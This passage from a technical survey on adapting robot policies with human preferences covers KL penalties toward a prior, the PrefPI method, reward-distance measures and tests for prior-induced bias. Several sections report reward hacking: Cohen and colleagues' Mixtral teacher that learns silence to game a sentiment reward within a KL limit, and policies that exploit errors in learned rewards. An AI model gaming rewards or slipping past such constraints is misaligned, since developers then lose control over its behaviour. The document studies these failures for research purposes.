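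This objection is convincing against a common way of building the prior, but not against the penalty itself, which worked well with better variances. The remedy is practical for small sets of demonstrations. A training epoch on a simulated cheetah took 12 seconds without it, 16 seconds with it on 1,000 data points, and 47 seconds with it on 15,000. A single demonstration was enough to match the results from 15.

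For preference learning, though, a well-calibrated prior is only a partial solution. It is uncertain in states the demonstrator never visited, but it is still confident wherever the demonstrator was consistent. If every demonstration approaches the drawer from the left, the prior's variance is small where the arm has to choose a side, so the policy incurs the full penalty for going right, even when the user prefers that. Rudner and colleagues trained on the true task reward, with a demonstrator who shared the goal, so their experiments don't cover this case.

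### Staying near an imitation of a trusted policy

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, question whether closeness to the prior makes a policy safe. They focus on the common case where the prior is a model trained to imitate people. The people may be trustworthy, but the penalty measures the policy's distance from the model rather than from the people.

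A new policy's distance from the imitation and its distance from the person can differ without limit. Suppose a person never rams a drawer, but the imitation gives ramming a probability of 1% because finite data can't show that the person never does it. A new policy that matches the imitation, including the 1% ramming, is at zero distance from the imitation and infinite distance from the person. Good imitation training makes the imitation cover what the person does, but doesn't ensure that it excludes what the person would never do.

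Their main theorem concerns an idealised Bayesian imitator, which considers every program that could have produced the person's behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. For any such program, there is another that behaves identically until an unprecedented event and then acts only to maximise the reward. The two are indistinguishable on past data. If the change adds 10 bits of code, the imitator must give the altered program at least 1/1,024 of the original's weight. A new policy can therefore switch to the altered behaviour at the first such event for a one-off penalty of about 7 nats, however long it continues afterwards. More training data barely helps, because simple unprecedented events keep occurring.

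Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a real language model, Mixtral. They trained one copy to act as a teacher, rewarding it for positive sentiment in the replies of a student played by an unmodified copy. Instead of a penalty, they imposed a strict limit on the total KL divergence over each 256-token conversation. With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the sentiment model scored as neutral, at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the divergence came at the start, because staying silent added almost none once the silence was established. With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher fell silent less consistently. A language model judge preferred the original model's teaching to the 10-nat version's 85% of the time and to the 20-nat version's 89% of the time.

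A limit of 10 nats allows any behaviour that the prior would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations in the training data had a teacher who kept answering with silence. They advise developers to measure the total divergence over an episode, because an average per token makes a permanent switch in behaviour look small in a long conversation.

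The theorem is about an imitator that nobody can build, and the authors acknowledge that their experiment does not test the theorem's claim that reward-maximising behaviour is simple. The experiment does show that a modest KL limit failed to keep a model's behaviour close to that of the people it imitated. How much this matters for a robot depends on where its prior came from. The objection applies in full if the prior is a network trained on a few demonstrations, but it largely doesn't apply if the prior is a controller that a developer has already run and trusts, because the penalty then measures distance from the trusted behaviour itself.

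The proposed remedy is an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability it has under any plausible model of the demonstrator. When the models differ, the leftover probability goes to asking for help. A policy close to this imitator is also close to the real demonstrator, but no practical version of the imitator exists yet. It would also make anchoring worse for a user who disagrees with the demonstrator, because one plausible model in which the demonstrator never closes a drawer from the right would be enough to rule that action out.

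## Reaching behaviour that the prior policy never shows

A person can't prefer a clip they haven't seen, and a KL penalty rules out any behaviour to which the prior policy gives zero probability. A user who wants a behaviour the prior policy never shows may still reach it in stages. Feedback shifts the policy a little, and in the next round the user chooses among the slightly different clips it produces.

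### Effective support and repeated rounds

Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PrefPI*, tested this idea on robot policies. They define a policy's effective support as the set of complete runs whose probability density is at least a small threshold $\varepsilon$:

$$\{\tau : p(\tau)\ge\varepsilon\}$$

Here $\tau$ is a run, the whole sequence of states and actions. A run outside the effective support is possible, but it will almost certainly not be among the few dozen that a person watches.

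Suppose a user wants an arm to lift a cube 20 cm on its way to a plate, and the prior policy lifts it between 8 and 14 cm. In one round of feedback, the user can choose the 14 cm lifts over the 8 cm ones but can't show a preference for 20 cm, because no clip shows a lift that high. If the next policy lifts the cube between 11 and 17 cm, the user can choose the 17 cm lifts from a new batch of clips.

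In an idealised case, each round keeps the preferred 40% of runs and the next policy reproduces their distribution exactly. Every kind of run in that 40% then becomes 2.5 times as likely. A 20 cm lift that began at one in a million would reach about 1% after ten rounds, since $2.5^{10}\approx 9{,}500$. Real policies reproduce the distribution less exactly. The early batches would contain no 20 cm lifts, so the network has to generalise from lower ones and may do so badly.

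### How PrefPI works

Like FDPP, PrefPI adapts diffusion policies, and it also works on closely related models. In each round, the current policy performs $N$ runs, and the user picks the $m$ they like best. The same network then learns to imitate the preferred runs when its instruction includes a special marker, and all the successful runs collected so far when it doesn't.

When the robot acts, the system amplifies the difference between these two branches, a technique called classifier-free guidance. At each refinement step, the network predicts one direction without the marker, $v$, and another with it, $v^+$. The policy moves along

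$$v+w\,(v^+-v).$$

With $w=0$ the robot behaves as in its general successful runs, and with $w=1$ it imitates the preferred ones. Rho and colleagues used $w=5$ in their main simulations, which pushes the policy past the preferred runs in the direction that separates them from the rest. In terms of probabilities, the ideal result is

$$p_w(\tau)\propto p(\tau)\left(\frac{p^+(\tau)}{p(\tau)}\right)^w,$$

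where $p$ is the general distribution and $p^+$ the preferred one.

*Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2025) introduced the idea that guidance can improve a policy. It proves that the guided policy does at least as well as the original if the ratio never falls as an action's advantage rises. For one choice of ratio, the guided policy is exactly the optimum under a KL penalty, with $w=1/\beta$. A developer can therefore adjust how closely the robot follows the prior by changing $w$, without retraining. The method needs a measure of which actions are good, which PrefPI gets from the user's selections without fitting a reward model.

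### What the monotonicity proof covers

The proof for PrefPI assumes that the user ranks runs by a hidden utility $U$. A run with utility $u$ makes the selection if at most $m-1$ of the other $N-1$ runs beat it. If $F(u)$ is the share of the policy's runs with utility $u$ or less, the probability of this is

$$g(u)=\sum_{j=0}^{m-1}\binom{N-1}{j}\,[1-F(u)]^{j}\,F(u)^{N-1-j},$$

which never falls as $u$ rises. Bayes' rule makes $p^+(\tau)$ proportional to $p(\tau)\,g(U(\tau))$, so the guided distribution is proportional to $p(\tau)\,g(U(\tau))^w$. Differentiating its average utility gives

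$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w}\,\mathbb E_{p_w}[U]=\operatorname{Cov}_{p_w}\big(U,\log g(U)\big)\ge 0.$$

The covariance can't be negative because both quantities rise with $U$. Stronger guidance therefore never lowers the average utility.

This result requires a user who ranks consistently, two branches that reproduce their distributions exactly, and guidance that acts on complete runs. It covers only the property the user ranks by, so if the user ranks lifts by height alone, the proof does not guarantee that the cube still reaches the plate.

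The practical algorithm departs from these conditions in several ways. The general branch trains on successes from every round, not on the current policy's runs, because Rho and colleagues wanted to preserve variety. Guidance acts on each refinement step inside the policy instead of on complete runs. In the simulations, the preferred 40% came only from successful runs and went into a buffer of 40. Each round added at most 16 runs, so the buffer also held choices from earlier rounds.

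The proof also accounts for little of how far the policy moves. When 16 runs are chosen from 40, a run at the median has about a 10% chance of being chosen, one at the 70th percentile about 91%, and anything above the 80th almost 100%. Exact guidance would therefore treat a run at the 80th percentile and the best run ever seen almost equally, whatever the value of $w$. If lift heights are normally distributed, exact guidance with $w=5$ raises the average by about 1.1 standard deviations per round, compared with 0.95 for imitating the chosen runs.

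The result changes if each branch learns a normal distribution. If the two distributions have equal spread and means 0.95 standard deviations apart, their ratio keeps growing with height, and guidance with $w=5$ moves the average by nearly five standard deviations. Large shifts therefore probably depend on the networks extrapolating beyond the runs they have seen, which the proof doesn't cover. Frans and colleagues saw a similar gap between theory and practice when they used a yes-or-no criterion for good actions. In theory $w$ should make no difference with such a criterion, but they found that varying it could still improve performance.

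### Results on robots

Most of the experiments used PI0.5, a large pretrained model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. On the real arm, it failed every attempt to put a cube on a plate, so Rho and colleagues fine-tuned it on 100 demonstrations and used the resulting policy as the prior.

| Setting | Preference | Runs labelled | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real arm | Lift the cube higher | 150 | 10.7 cm to 19.8 cm |
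| Real arm | Finish sooner | 150 | 19.8 s to 10.8 s |
| Simulation | Lift a bowl higher | 320 | 65% higher |
| Simulation | Push a plate further sideways | 200 | 106% further |
| Simulation, three tasks | Finish sooner | 400 | 25% to 38% faster |

The 150 lifts came in three rounds of 50. Choosing 20 of 50 runs implies 600 comparisons between a chosen run and a rejected one, so a selection gives more information than the same number of separate pairs. Three further rounds raised the height only to 20.4 cm. In another test on the real arm, the distance the robot threw the cube grew about 4.5 times. Success on the real arm stayed above 90% in most rounds.

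In simulation, stronger steering lowered the success rate. It mostly stayed above 90% during the early rounds, which produced about half of the total shift, but fell by 20% to 30% with further rounds. A user can stop early, but only if they track success separately from the preference.

Plots of the simulated paths before and after adaptation barely overlap, which is good evidence that the policy left its original effective support. But all of these preferences vary along a continuous scale, so the policy can always try a slightly higher lift next. For a user who wants the drawer closed from the right, an approach from straight ahead could serve as a step between left and right. But if the arm hits the handle on that approach, or the user likes it no better than the approach from the left, the feedback doesn't move the policy toward the right side. The experiments did not test a switch between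 two separate ways of doing a task.

### Comparison with other ways of using the labels

Rho and colleagues compared PrefPI with filtered imitation, DSRL, direct preference optimisation and FDPP on RoboMimic, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. Each method received 50 labelled runs per round from its own current policy. Filtered imitation repeatedly fine-tunes the policy on the preferred runs. DSRL keeps the diffusion policy and uses reinforcement learning to choose the noise it starts from.

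PrefPI shifted behaviour the most on two of the three tasks, putting a can down further away and finishing sooner. On the third, which rewarded a detour before picking up an object, FDPP produced a larger detour and succeeded more often, while PrefPI's success rate fell to about 30%. However, FDPP used about twice as many environment steps as PrefPI and made no meaningful progress on the speed task. Direct preference optimisation shifted behaviour less than PrefPI, and the other two methods barely shifted it.

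Filtered imitation also had fresh clips in every round, so fresh clips alone were not enough. It probably fell short because each round of imitation reduces the variety that the next round needs. Suppose a policy's lift heights follow a normal distribution, and the next policy learns a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of the highest 40%. The standard deviation then falls to 56% of its previous value in each round, so the steps shrink and the average never rises by more than about 2.2 of the original standard deviations. Guidance takes longer steps, and the stored successes help to keep the general branch broad.

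The comparison has a common weakness: the researchers who developed one method also implemented the competing ones. They did try to improve the competing methods' performance, for example by updating FDPP's reward model in every round. They also stabilised direct preference optimisation, which had tended to make the policy worse at reproducing the rejected runs instead of better at reproducing the preferred ones.

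The advantage disappeared when the prior policy already showed the behaviour that the labels favoured. In three tasks where the prior succeeded about half the time and the labels favoured success, filtered imitation and PrefPI did best overall, with filtered imitation slightly ahead on two of the tasks. That fits the formula, since $w=1$ already gives the distribution of preferred runs. FDPP did much worse, possibly because 50 labelled runs per round were too few to fit an accurate reward model. A developer whose prior already produces good examples may therefore only need to imitate them.

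### Variety in the prior

In the detour task where PrefPI did badly, the prior policy's behaviour also varied unusually little. Over 250 runs, its detours averaged 1.90 cm with a standard deviation of 0.022 cm, or 1.1% of the mean. The standard deviation was 6.8% of the mean in the detour experiments with PI0.5 in simulation and 27.2% on the real arm, and PrefPI did better in both.

To test whether variety in the demonstrations was the cause, Rho and colleagues trained two priors to move a bowl, each on 100 synthetic demonstrations centred on a height of 15 cm. Heights ranged from 12.5 to 17.5 cm in the broad set and from 14 to 16 cm in the narrow one. After adaptation, the policy with the broad prior lifted the bowl to about 24 cm with over 85% success, while the policy with the narrow prior reached about 20 cm with roughly 50% success.

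This is fairly direct evidence that variety helps, though it comes from one task and three training runs per prior. Rho and colleagues suggest that a varied prior gives guidance a clearer direction and keeps the robot competent as it moves into unfamiliar positions. The demonstrations in this test varied in height, which was also what the user cared about. A drawer policy trained at many speeds but always from the left might gain nothing from that variety when the user wants the robot to work from the right.

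Variety can also help by providing behaviours to combine. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) ask people to compare runs separately on qualities they name themselves, such as speed or care. A policy learns to imitate existing runs given their scores on every quality, and the user can then request high scores on several at once. In one simulated test, the initial data contained fast runs that put a nut on the left peg and slow runs that put it on the right, while the gowas a fast run to the right. They report that their policies could combine behaviours in ways absent from the data. The method still needs some runs that put the nut on the right peg.

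### A parallel dispute about language models

Researchers disagree about a similar question in language models, namely whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only raises the probability of solutions it could already produce. Studies of this question use thousands of attempts scored by a program, which might check whether a mathematical answer is correct, rather than a few human labels. They are therefore evidence about whether training can move a policy outside the prior's effective support, but not about how many human preferences that takes.

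In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared trained models with their base models by counting the problems each solved at least once in $k$ attempts. Trained models solved more when $k$ was small, but base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at $k=128$. Yue and colleagues concluded that current training didn't create new reasoning. ProRL, a 2025 method, trains for much longer on more varied tasks, and its developers concluded the opposite.

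*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with ProRL, then checked ProRL's models question by question. Given the same number of attempts, in the thousands, the second version solved 48 questions that the base model did not, but failed to solve 175 that the base model did. Some gains were large. On a puzzle called boxnet, the first version of ProRL solved 49% of the questions within 16,384 attempts, compared with 35% for the base model.

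Work from 2026 gives evidence both for and against the idea that training lets a model solve problems its base model cannot, and makes the conditions clearer. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), short training fixed 29 problems, all of which the base model could already solve within 64 attempts. Similarly, in the practical report *What Broke & Why* (2026), the base model solved 20 of 30 problems and the trained model solved 19. But in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that standard training does make some previously unsolved problems solvable, although larger losses elsewhere hide the gain. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, the model solved more hard problems within 256 attempts than its base did.

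Liu (2026) proves in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* that such losses are unavoidable if training only reweights existing strategies and each strategy is the only one that solves certain problems. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) give evidence in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* that training can do more than reweight. They trained a small model on single steps of a symbol-rewriting game, then rewarded only correct final answers. The model learned to merge several steps into one and could solve problems within 16 attempts that the base model never solved in 1,024. This worked only if the original training data contained chains of steps, so the prior still had to supply the components of the new strategy.

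*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a rare action must succeed before training adopts it. Small models played a puzzle in groups of attempts. A training run had a 50% chance of learning the action when about 35 groups were expected to contain a success with it. When the action appeared in 1 of 232 relevant decisions or fewer in the original data, none of 90 training runs learned it, even with 102,400 attempts each. At the 1-in-232 level, 15 of 20 runs learned it with four or eight times as many attempts. Splitting a fixed budget into eight restarts from the base model cut the success rate from nine in ten to three in ten. This favours continuing from the latest policy, as PrefPI does.

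PrefPI works with only 150 runs partly because a ranking can reward partial progress. Even when all 50 lifts in a batch are low, the user can still pick the highest 20. In the puzzle, a failed attempt gets no reward, so the model learns nothing from a group with no successes.

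## Testing whether the prior policy has biased the result

Suppose a user wants the drawer closed from the right, but the arm still closes it from the left after the user has answered 100 comparisons. The final behaviour alone doesn't show whether the reward model learned the wrong preference, a penalty kept the policy too close to the prior policy, or 100 comparisons were too few.

Running five tests in order can help find the cause. Comparing starting points and retraining on the frozen reward are published methods. The planted preference and the choice of held-out comparisons are inferred from how anchoring arises. The five tests together are not an established protocol.

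### Step 1: a control from scratch

The control run starts the policy from random weights but uses the same number of labels, learning algorithm and initial reward model weights as the run with the prior policy. It has no penalty for diverging from the prior policy. It also collects its own clips, because using the prior policy's clips would let that policy's behaviour influence the control's learned reward.

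The developer should report labels and environment steps separately, and should train the control until its performance levels off. If both runs stop as soon as the run with the prior policy has learned the task, the control's slow start could be mistaken for a bad reward function.

*Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) applies this kind of control to a language model, with the unmodified base model in place of random weights. A 4-billion-parameter model was trained with reinforcement learning for 300 steps from each of three starting points, with identical settings. Starting from a version that had imitated an expert gave a higher training reward than starting from the base model but no better results on held-out tasks, so judging by training reward alone would have made that prior look useful.

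### Step 2: a second prior

The second prior should do the task about as well as the first but in a different way, because two priors trained on the same left-handed demonstrations could lead to the same wrong result. If the user and the number of labels stay the same, but runs from a left-handed prior end on the left and runs from a right-handed prior end on the right, the prior has determined the side.

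Reward models for language models usually start from the weights of an existing language model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) ran what amounts to a two-prior test by training one reward model from Llama and one from Gemma on identical comparisons with identical settings. They then had each model score every possible one-word answer to questions such as "What is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama version ranked words about freedom and achievement higher, and words about love and friendship lower, than the Gemma version did. The gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. Mitigating the gap took about 100,000 comparisons, and even then a model based on Qwen still differed from the other two.

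One-word answers are a narrow test, and the training used low-rank adaptation, which may have preserved more of the starting model. Still, the result makes it doubtful that a few hundred labels would remove a bias they don't directly address.

*CriticHack* (2026) compares robot policies on a drawer task. Training on general-purpose learned rewards made the robot succeed more often but also act on the wrong object more often, whereas training on the simulator's true reward increased only success. The learned rewards increased the opening of distractor objects more than the true reward did for both initial policies tested, which suggests that the rewards caused the problem, rather than a particular initial policy. KL distance from the initial policy did not distinguish policies with the problem from those without it, because both ended about equally far away. A developer should therefore measure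 the behaviour in question, such as the side of approach, as well as success.

Even if runs with two different priors give the same result, the reward model's starting weights, which all the runs share, could still have biased it. The preference for handles in the 2022 few-shot method could have appeared whatever policy the arm started from. One run with a randomly initialised reward model would test for this, although 100 labels may be too few to train it.

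### Step 3: a planted preference

In simulation, a program can supply the labels, so the developer can test whether the arm learns a preference that opposes the prior's usual behaviour. If the prior closes the drawer from the left 99% of the time, the program would reward closing the drawer and add a bonus for closing it from the right. A policy trained directly on that reward shows how the arm would behave if it adapted fully.

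The closest published experiments each lack one part of this test. Marta and colleagues planted a preference for the right but trained their policies from scratch. Rho and colleagues started from a prior policy but mostly tested preferences that vary continuously, such as lifting height.

The developer can also plant a preference for the left. If the arm learns it from 20 labels but needs 300 to learn a preference for the right, the ratio of 15 measures anchoring. In another version, there is no preference about side, and the labels depend only on whether the drawer shuts. If the adapted reward still scores left-hand closings higher, the prior has biased it without any wrong labels, as the reference policy did in the tomato task.

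The test also needs checking. To choose a measure of bias, Christian and colleagues fine-tuned a Gemma model to favour ten words about authority, then looked for the measure that best recovered those words. A developer could similarly write a drawer reward that counts only left-hand closings and confirm that the later steps detect this preference.

### Step 4: new policies on the frozen reward

The relearning test, run here without a penalty, checks the adapted reward separately from the prior policy. Training several new policies on each learned reward, as McKinney and colleagues did, helps show whether differences in the results come from the rewards or from luck in policy training.

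Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, show how much training a new policy on a learned reward can reveal. In a simulated maze, they used a method that learns a reward from demonstrations while training a policy on it. The two policies trained this way scored −5.4 and −5.1, about as well as a policy trained on the true reward (−5.2). New policies trained on the same two learned rewards scored −27.3 and −30.7.

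To learn more about the policy, the developer can take the reward from the control run and continue training the prior policy on it, with the usual penalty. If a policy trained from random weights on that reward ends up on the right-hand side but the prior policy stays on the left, something in the policy's training is blocking the change.

### Step 5: comparisons from outside the prior's behaviour

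Accuracy on the prior policy's own clips can't reveal a bias toward one side, so the test pairs should include right-hand closings that the reward model has never trained on. These closings could come from the second prior, a scripted controller or a person moving the arm by hand. A user can label 100 such pairs in about seven minutes. A reward model no better than chance would score between 40% and 60% on them about 95% of the time.

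*RoboReward* (2026) supports using held-out accuracy, since reward models with smaller errors on held-out episodes generally trained better policies on three simulated manipulation tasks. However, *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for language-model rewards, reports that some reward models scored well on the benchmark but did worse in reinforcement learning, either because they came from a different model family than the policy or because the training prompts were unfamiliar. The held-out clips need to resemble what the new policy will do, including the behaviour it has yet to learn.

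### Measuring the distance between rewards

When the true reward is known, as with a planted preference, a developer can compare it directly with the adapted reward. Subtracting one from the other would be misleading, because rewards with very different values can favour the same behaviour. Gleave and colleagues' measure, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), removes such differences when they come from an added constant, a positive scale factor or potential shaping.

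Potential shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\Phi$ gives each state a number and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. An arm might earn a bonus for moving towards the handle and lose it again by moving away. Over a long run these bonuses cancel, apart from a term fixed by the starting state, so the best policy stays the same. EPIC removes them by transforming each reward $R$ into

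$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb E\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are states drawn independently and $A$ is a randomly drawn action. It then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two transformed rewards over a sample of transitions, and the distance is

$$D_{\text{EPIC}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

Equivalent rewards have a distance of 0, opposite rewards 1, and unrelated rewards about 0.71.

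The distance depends on the sample because the correlation gives common transitions the most weight. For example, the user's true reward might give 10 for a left-hand closing and 15 for a right-hand one, while the learned reward gives 10 for the left and 0 for the right, and both give 0 for hovering. For simplicity, this example counts each clip as one transition and skips the shaping step.

| Sample | Correlation | Distance |
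|---|---|---|
| 50% hovering, 49.9% left, 0.1% right | 0.996 | 0.05 |
| 50% hovering, 25% left, 25% right | 0.33 | 0.58 |

On the left-handed prior's own clips, a reward that would train the wrong behaviour looks almost perfect.

Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage to expose this weakness. It matches the true reward except near one rarely visited state, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.017 on transitions from a random policy and 0.00005 on an expert's, but 0.397 on a mixture of the two. Policies trained on Mirage scored −30.4. For the learned rewards in the same maze, EPIC distances varied by less than a factor of two between samples, and the rewards' ranking stayed the same.

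The recommended sample covers all plausible transitions. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) takes half its observations from a random policy and half from a policy trained on the true reward. In the drawer example, that mixture could still contain few left-hand closings, because the random policy rarely closes the drawer and the trained policy uses the right hand. The sample therefore also needs runs from the prior policy.

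It also matters which reward the adapted reward is compared with. Marta and colleagues measured EPIC distances for Drawer Close from the original reward, which shows how much of the old task survived. On this measure, an adapted reward that ignored every new label would get a perfect score of zero.

#### Newer distances

EPIC pairs states at random, so it can evaluate a learned reward on impossible transitions, such as a robot jumping across a room. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) found in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* that this can make EPIC rank rewards in the wrong order. On a simulated reaching task with transitions from a random policy, EPIC put a reward learned from preferences slightly closer to the true reward (0.165) than one fitted to exact reward values (0.182), although policies trained on them scored 33 and 82 respectively. Their measure, DARD, uses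 a model of the environment to compare rewards only on transitions that are nearly possible, and ranked the two correctly. But it becomes sensitive to noise when neighbouring transitions have almost the same reward, which is common for robots that move in small steps. The reward models for Drawer Close take only a state and an action as input, so EPIC can't evaluate them on an impossible next state, though it can still pair a state with an unusual action.

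*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) introduces a family of distances between reward functions that bound worst-case regret from above and below. In small random environments, one of these distances had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD. Estimates are less reliable in continuous tasks. In a reaching task, two equivalent rewards had an estimated distance of about 0.9 instead of 0, although the estimates still put the tested rewards in the expected order. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) adapts EPIC's transformation to datasets that contain only a small fraction of possible transitions.

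A smaller distance between rewards doesn't necessarily mean better training. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared automatically designed rewards with the benchmarks' own on ten Meta-World tasks and four other control tasks. The correlation between EPIC distance and benchmark performance was −0.08 on the Meta-World tasks and +0.08 on the others. The sample used to compute the distance came from a competent policy and may have been too narrow, but rewards can also differ substantially and still train good policies. In the drawer task, the distance is therefore more useful for finding where rewards disagree than for choosing which one to use.

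### A worked example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. A program supplies the labels and marks right-hand closings of a drawer as better. Prior L closes the drawer from the left 98% of the time, prior R closes it from the right 98% of the time, and the control starts from random weights. Each starting point gets five runs of 100 labels, with a KL penalty on the runs that start from a prior. A person would need about 100 minutes to give all 1,500 labels.

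Each row shows a different possible outcome. The first four result columns give the share of closings from the right, averaged over five runs. The last column gives the accuracy of the rewards learned from prior L, measured on held-out pairs of left-hand and right-hand closings.

| Likely cause | From prior L | From prior R | Control | New policies on L's frozen reward | Accuracy, left against right |
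|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful prior | 92% | 96% | 91% | 90% | 93% |
| Biased reward | 7% | 95% | 90% | 6% | 28% |
| Sound reward, strong penalty | 12% | 97% | 92% | 91% | 91% |
| Too few labels | 45% | 63% | 52% | 47% | 55% |

In the first row, all three starting points lead to the preferred behaviour. If prior L also took 50,000 steps to shut the drawer reliably and the control took 400,000, the prior cut practice by seven eighths without affecting the side, so the developer can keep it.

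In the second row, even new policies close from the left, so the reward itself is biased. Loosening the penalty would let the policy follow the biased reward more closely, so the developer should instead collect comparisons between left-hand and right-hand closings, remove any automatic labels that favour the prior, and refit the reward.

It may then be better to restart from the original policy than to continue from the latest one. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes four rounds of feedback on a small language model, with a larger reward model in place of people. Restarting from the original policy in each round was the most robust choice. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover once they had exploited errors in the reward, even after the reward model had new data. The puzzle experiments that favoured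 continuing from the latest policy used a correct check for success, so there was no faulty reward to exploit.

In the third row, new policies trained on the frozen reward use the right side, but the run that starts from prior L stays on the left. Chen and colleagues saw a similar effect with a large penalty in Push-T. The remedy is a smaller penalty, or one that applies only to skills such as reaching and gripping. Poor exploration could produce the same result. If the arm still closes from the left with the penalty removed, it needs practice that starts on the right, perhaps guided by prior R.

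The fourth row averages runs with very different results. The five runs from prior L might end at 3%, 11%, 38%, 78% and 95%, with accuracy close to chance. More labels that compare the two sides should help. If accuracy doesn't rise after another 100 of these labels, the reward model may be unable to represent the preference, or its starting weights may be making the preference hard to learn.

A biased reward and a strong penalty can occur together. The developer should then correct the reward first, because the penalty limits the damage in the meantime.

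### When the tests are inconclusive

Real tasks have no true reward from which a developer could measure distance, and a test with a planted preference shows only that the procedure can overcome a habit in simulation. The user can still judge the outcome by comparing final runs from each starting point, without being told which starting point each run came from. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) offers a measure that compares a reward's ranking of behaviours with a person's and is unaffected by potential-based shaping.

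Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping rewards learned by different methods or from different data, since a larger group is more likely to be correct. That reasoning is weaker when the rewards share a prior, which can introduce the same error into all of them. The distance between the rewards learned from prior L and prior R would be more informative.

Five runs per group are enough to detect only large effects. If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between two groups of five is about plus or minus 29 points. Detecting a true difference of 10 points four times out of five would take about 63 runs per group. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explains how to do these calculations. For comparing algorithms across many environments, *Position* (2024) puts the minimum at about 100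 runs per algorithm and environment. Detecting the gap between 7% and 90% in the example takes far fewer runs. If the starting point made no difference, every result in one group of five would be higher than every result in the other in only one in 126 experiments.

Occasional anchoring is easier to miss. If it occurs in 30% of runs, there is a 17% chance that none of five runs will show it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) recommends confidence intervals and the interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the runs. The interquartile mean is sensible for comparing algorithms, but here it could discard the one run in five that stayed on the left, so the developer should report every run.

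The control can also fail because random exploration never shuts the drawer. In simulation, training another policy from random weights on the true reward would check for this. If that policy also fails, the control's failure is not evidence that the labels were too few or that the prior's reward is better. A policy that starts from goal-free exploration, as in PEBBLE, is then a better control.
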